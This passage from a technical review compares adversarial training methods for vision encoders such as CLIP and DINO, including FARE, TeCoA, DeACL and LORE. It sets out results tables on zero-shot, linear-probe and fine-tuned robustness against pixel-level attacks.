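| TeCoA, 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA moved the features of clean images further than an attack moved those of either FARE encoder. This shift would affect every image given to an old head, trained on the original encoder's features, but not a new head trained on TeCoA's own clean features. The table doesn't show how far an attack moves TeCoA's features from their clean positions.

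LLaVA's language model was trained on the original CLIP features, so replacing only the encoder tests whether an existing head still works with the new features. Schlarmann and colleagues did this and averaged the scores over two captioning and two question-answering tasks. The clean score was 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 with FARE trained at 2/255, and 61.6 with TeCoA trained at 2/255. Under attack at 4/255, the scores were 1.0, 20.1 and 19.0, respectively. The language model therefore remained usable with FARE, though far from fully protected. FARE's loss covered only the class token, while LLaVA uses all the tokens from the second-to-last layer, so the benefit extended beyond the output that FARE trained.

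*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) found a similar contrast in tokenizers, networks that turn images into sequences of codes. Adversarial training with Imagenette labels gave the best clean and robust accuracy on Imagenette. But when the researchers put the resulting tokenizer back into a larger image-text model, clean performance on other tasks fell sharply. Label-free training improved robustness on other datasets too.

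### Zero-shot accuracy of TeCoA and FARE

For their main comparison, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for two epochs with each method, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. They then ran head attacks on the zero-shot classifier, using two components of AutoAttack for 100 rounds each on 1,000 images per dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | Same, 2/255 | Same, 4/255 |
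|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA did better on ImageNet, whose labels and prompts it had used in training. On the other datasets, FARE kept about 7 points more clean accuracy, and neither method was consistently more robust.

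FARE's 0.5-point lead over TeCoA in the last column comes almost entirely from PCAM, a tumour-detection task on which even clean accuracy is near chance. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%.

Individual datasets differ much more than the averages suggest. These figures are for the encoders trained at 2/255.

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | FARE, clean | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 |
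|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 50.1 | 70.5 | 22.2 | 26.0 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 51.8 | 70.6 | 27.6 | 31.2 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 87.5 | 89.5 | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| STL10 | 99.3 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 12.8 | 6.2 |

TeCoA lost 27.8 points of clean accuracy on car models, while FARE lost only 7.4. ImageNet's classes make few distinctions between car models, so TeCoA's loss does little to preserve the features that distinguish them. On EuroSAT's satellite photographs, both encoders lost more than half their accuracy. FARE's loss preserves features only on its ImageNet training images, few of which resemble satellite photographs.

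The training recipe matters as much as the loss. Schlarmann and colleagues compared Mao and colleagues' published TeCoA encoder, a ViT-B/32, with their own version, trained against perturbations of the same size, 1/255. The published encoder was trained for ten epochs with two steps of PGD, and theirs for two epochs with 10 steps. This change raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 54.6% to 70.3%, and accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 35.8% to 53.2%. On the other datasets, both versions had 38.2% accuracy under the same attack.

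Rankings in later papers are hard to compare. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that its method, TGA-ZSR, had robust accuracy 23.84 points higher than FARE's and clean accuracy 3.41 points lower. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TGA-ZSR was trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has only 100,000 images, each 64 pixels wide. The same settings worked less well on full ImageNet.

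Schlarmann and colleagues did not test linear probes or kNN. The closest substitute is a similarity task in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), in which the encoder must choose which of two images looks more like a third. This is effectively a nearest-neighbour decision with two stored images, although the correct answers come from human judgements rather than class labels. FARE and TeCoA each raised CLIP's accuracy on clean images by 3 to 7 points. FARE also improved DINO and DINOv2 on this task, so training an encoder to resist attack does not necessarily damage the distances that kNN uses.

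### A hardened DINO that resists only feature attacks

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether DeACL protects a linear probe. They fine-tuned DINO ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for 100 epochs at a budget of 4/255, then froze the encoder and trained probes on three other datasets. They used the same feature and head attacks as on DINOv2, again at 8/255.

| Dataset | Encoder | Clean | Feature attack | Head attack |
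|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeACL | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | original | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | DeACL | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL10 | original | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| STL10 | DeACL | 97% | 83% | 23% |

With DeACL, the probe still had almost no protection against the head attack on CIFAR-10. Running only the feature attack would have suggested that DeACL had largely solved the problem.

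Segmentation followed the same pattern. On Pascal VOC, the hardened encoder scored 51 on clean images, 30 under a feature attack and 2 under an attack on the segmentation head. When estimating the distance to objects, its error was 0.68 on clean images, 0.92 under a feature attack and 1.71 under an attack on the distance-estimation head. Fine-tuning barely helped against that last attack, under which the original encoder's error was 1.79.

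Longer training did not close the gap. Most of the protection against feature attacks appeared within about 10 epochs. Protection against head attacks hardly changed during training, except on STL10, where it improved over the first 20 epochs.

### How a small movement can still change the label

A feature attack maximises the length of the displacement, but the longest displacement need not be the most harmful, as Mousavi and colleagues found with speech encoders. In the 768-dimensional feature space of DINO's ViT-B, a displacement in a random direction typically has only 1/√768 of its length, or about 3.6%, along any particular line. If the nearest boundary is 1 unit away, a random displacement of length 5 typically moves the feature only 0.18 units towards or away from it. A head attack can cross that boundary with a displacement only slightly longer than 1, because it moves the feature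 straight towards it.

DeACL's loss penalises these directions equally. A 5° turn adds only 0.004 to 1 − cosine, whether or not it crosses a decision boundary. Training can therefore reach a very low loss even though an attack can still move the features enough to change many labels.

The feature attack may also have been too weak. DeACL constrains the feature's direction but not its length, and Kowalczuk and colleagues used Euclidean distance in their attack. Doubling a feature of length 10 moves it by 10, while turning it by 30° moves it by only 5.2. The attack may therefore have used much of its perturbation budget to lengthen the feature, which changes no labels if the probe has no biases. A feature attack that minimised the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features would test this.

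Measuring how far each attack moved the features would also help explain the difference in accuracy. Both attacks had the same limit on pixel changes, so any image the head attack found was also available to the feature attack. If the head attack moved the features further, the feature attack failed to find the largest displacement. If it moved them less, the direction of the displacement must explain the difference. Kowalczuk and colleagues report the accuracies but not these distances.

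### Why the original DeACL results looked better

Zhang and colleagues had tested DeACL against head attacks, with much better results. They trained a ResNet-18 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to clean images from the same dataset. Accuracy was 80.2% on clean images, 54.0% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, and 45.3% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 52.8%, 30.7% and 20.3%.

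Linear probes on DeACL's encoder were more robust than those on four earlier self-supervised encoders. The most robust of the four, AdvCL, had 42.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and took 12.6 GPU-days to train, compared with 0.45 for DeACL. A linear probe trained only on clean features can therefore get substantial protection from its encoder.

Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the difference to mismatched data. Zhang and colleagues used one dataset for every stage, whereas the DINO encoder was trained on ImageNet and then used on other datasets. Under the head attack, the probe kept more than 3% accuracy only on STL10, whose images come from ImageNet.

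Mismatch probably contributed, but it doesn't seem sufficient to explain the result. FARE training also used only ImageNet, and the encoder trained at 2/255 still had 25.9% zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.7% on STL10 under head attacks at 4/255, twice the perturbation size used in training. The comparison is imperfect because Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 images at their original 32 × 32 pixels, which gave the attacker only 3,072 values to change.

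Several other differences could have weakened the DINO encoder:

- Kowalczuk and colleagues trained at 4/255 but attacked at 8/255, while Zhang and colleagues used 8/255 for both.
- They used no weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Zhang and colleagues found that reducing this penalty from 0.0005 to 0.000001 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.3% to 34.8%.
- They describe the training perturbations as coming from the original encoder. Zhang and colleagues computed them on the encoder under training, so the attacks kept up with its changing weaknesses.

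Training DINO again at 8/255, with weight decay and fresh perturbations, would show how much of the failure remains.

### Linear probing and full fine-tuning from robust encoders

A user who downloads a robust encoder can freeze it or adapt it to a new task. Nern and colleagues compared linear probing, full fine-tuning, and probing followed by fine-tuning on the two robust encoders they had used to test their bounds. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent.

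| Encoder | Task | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
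| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

Freezing the CIFAR-100 encoder preserved the most robustness. Full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 23.3 points, but also raised the average displacement under attack from 0.98 to 8.93 and removed almost all the robustness.

The order reversed on two of the ImageNet encoder's tasks. Before adaptation, perturbations already moved its features a long way on the enlarged CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images, so a frozen encoder had little robustness to pass on. On Fashion-MNIST, probing followed by fine-tuning reduced the average displacement from 53.2 to 5.1. Nern and colleagues suggest that a large displacement before adaptation may indicate that the encoder needs fine-tuning. However, the ImageNet tests used the smaller budget, 1/255, and a fine-tuned network may not resist larger perturbations.

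*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical reason why a head trained on clean images can inherit robustness from its encoder. It analyses two-layer networks trained on images that each contain a few of many possible features, where a "feature" is one underlying property of the image rather than the encoder's output vector. Ordinary training lets each hidden unit respond to a mixture of features, so an attack on an active unit can also exploit features absent from the image. Adversarial training encourages each unit to respond to only one feature.

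In their model, the damage from an attack grows roughly with √(mk), where k is the number of active features and m is the number of features per unit. With k = 3, reducing m from 10 to 1 lowers √(mk) from 5.5 to 1.7, and training the head on clean data is then enough for good robustness. The proof assumes nearly pure units and a simple model of images, so it shows how a head can inherit robustness from its encoder, but not whether this will happen with DINO or CLIP.

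### Hardened encoders in 2025 and 2026

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that FARE becomes unstable at large training budgets. At 8/255 and 10/255, clean accuracy fell sharply early in training. Their method keeps FARE's loss but adds a limit on how far clean features may drift:

‖f′(x) − f(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖f(x)‖²

A small extra network sets the strength of this constraint for each image, and training strengthens it for images whose drift exceeds the limit. With ρ = 0.1, clean accuracy stayed higher and more stable, even at 10/255. LORE also gave a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than FARE with a fixed penalty on drift.

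The constraint limits the change in cosine similarity between an image and any prompt to 2√ρ. For ρ = 0.1 this is 0.63, far larger than the top CLIP prompt's usual lead over the next. Guaranteeing that an image with a lead of 0.05 keeps its clean label would require ρ below about 0.00016. The bound therefore does not guarantee LORE's high clean accuracy, which is an experimental result. Khodabandeh and colleagues worked mainly with CLIP and zero-shot classification, but also applied LORE to DINOv2.

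Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained FARE versions of two larger CLIP encoders, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, at 2/255 and found that FARE remained effective in zero-shot classification. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested robust encoders inside LLaVA on captioning and question answering, at 4/255 and 8/255.

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight fine-tuning methods, including TeCoA, FARE and its own method, TRAG. TRAG had the highest clean zero-shot accuracy on most datasets, and FARE again beat TeCoA on almost all of them. These papers use different training data, encoders and attacks, so the strongest encoders can't be put in a single ranking.

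For DINOv2, *Robustness Tokens* (2025) trains a few extra input tokens using only 1,600 ImageNet images. The paper covers all eight released DINOv2 encoders and focuses on feature attacks at 8/255. Such a defence also needs testing with head attacks, because Kowalczuk and colleagues' DINO encoder withstood most feature attacks but its probe remained vulnerable to head attacks.

There is the least evidence for nearest-neighbour classification. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* describes a defence for defect detectors that leaves DINOv2 unchanged. No one seems to have published a test of zero-shot, linear-probe and nearest-neighbour classification on the same adversarially trained encoder. Researchers could run one with the FARE-tuned CLIP encoders. They would fit a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour store to the original CLIP features, and another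 of each to the FARE-tuned features, then attack each classifier directly at the perturbation budget used to train the encoder.
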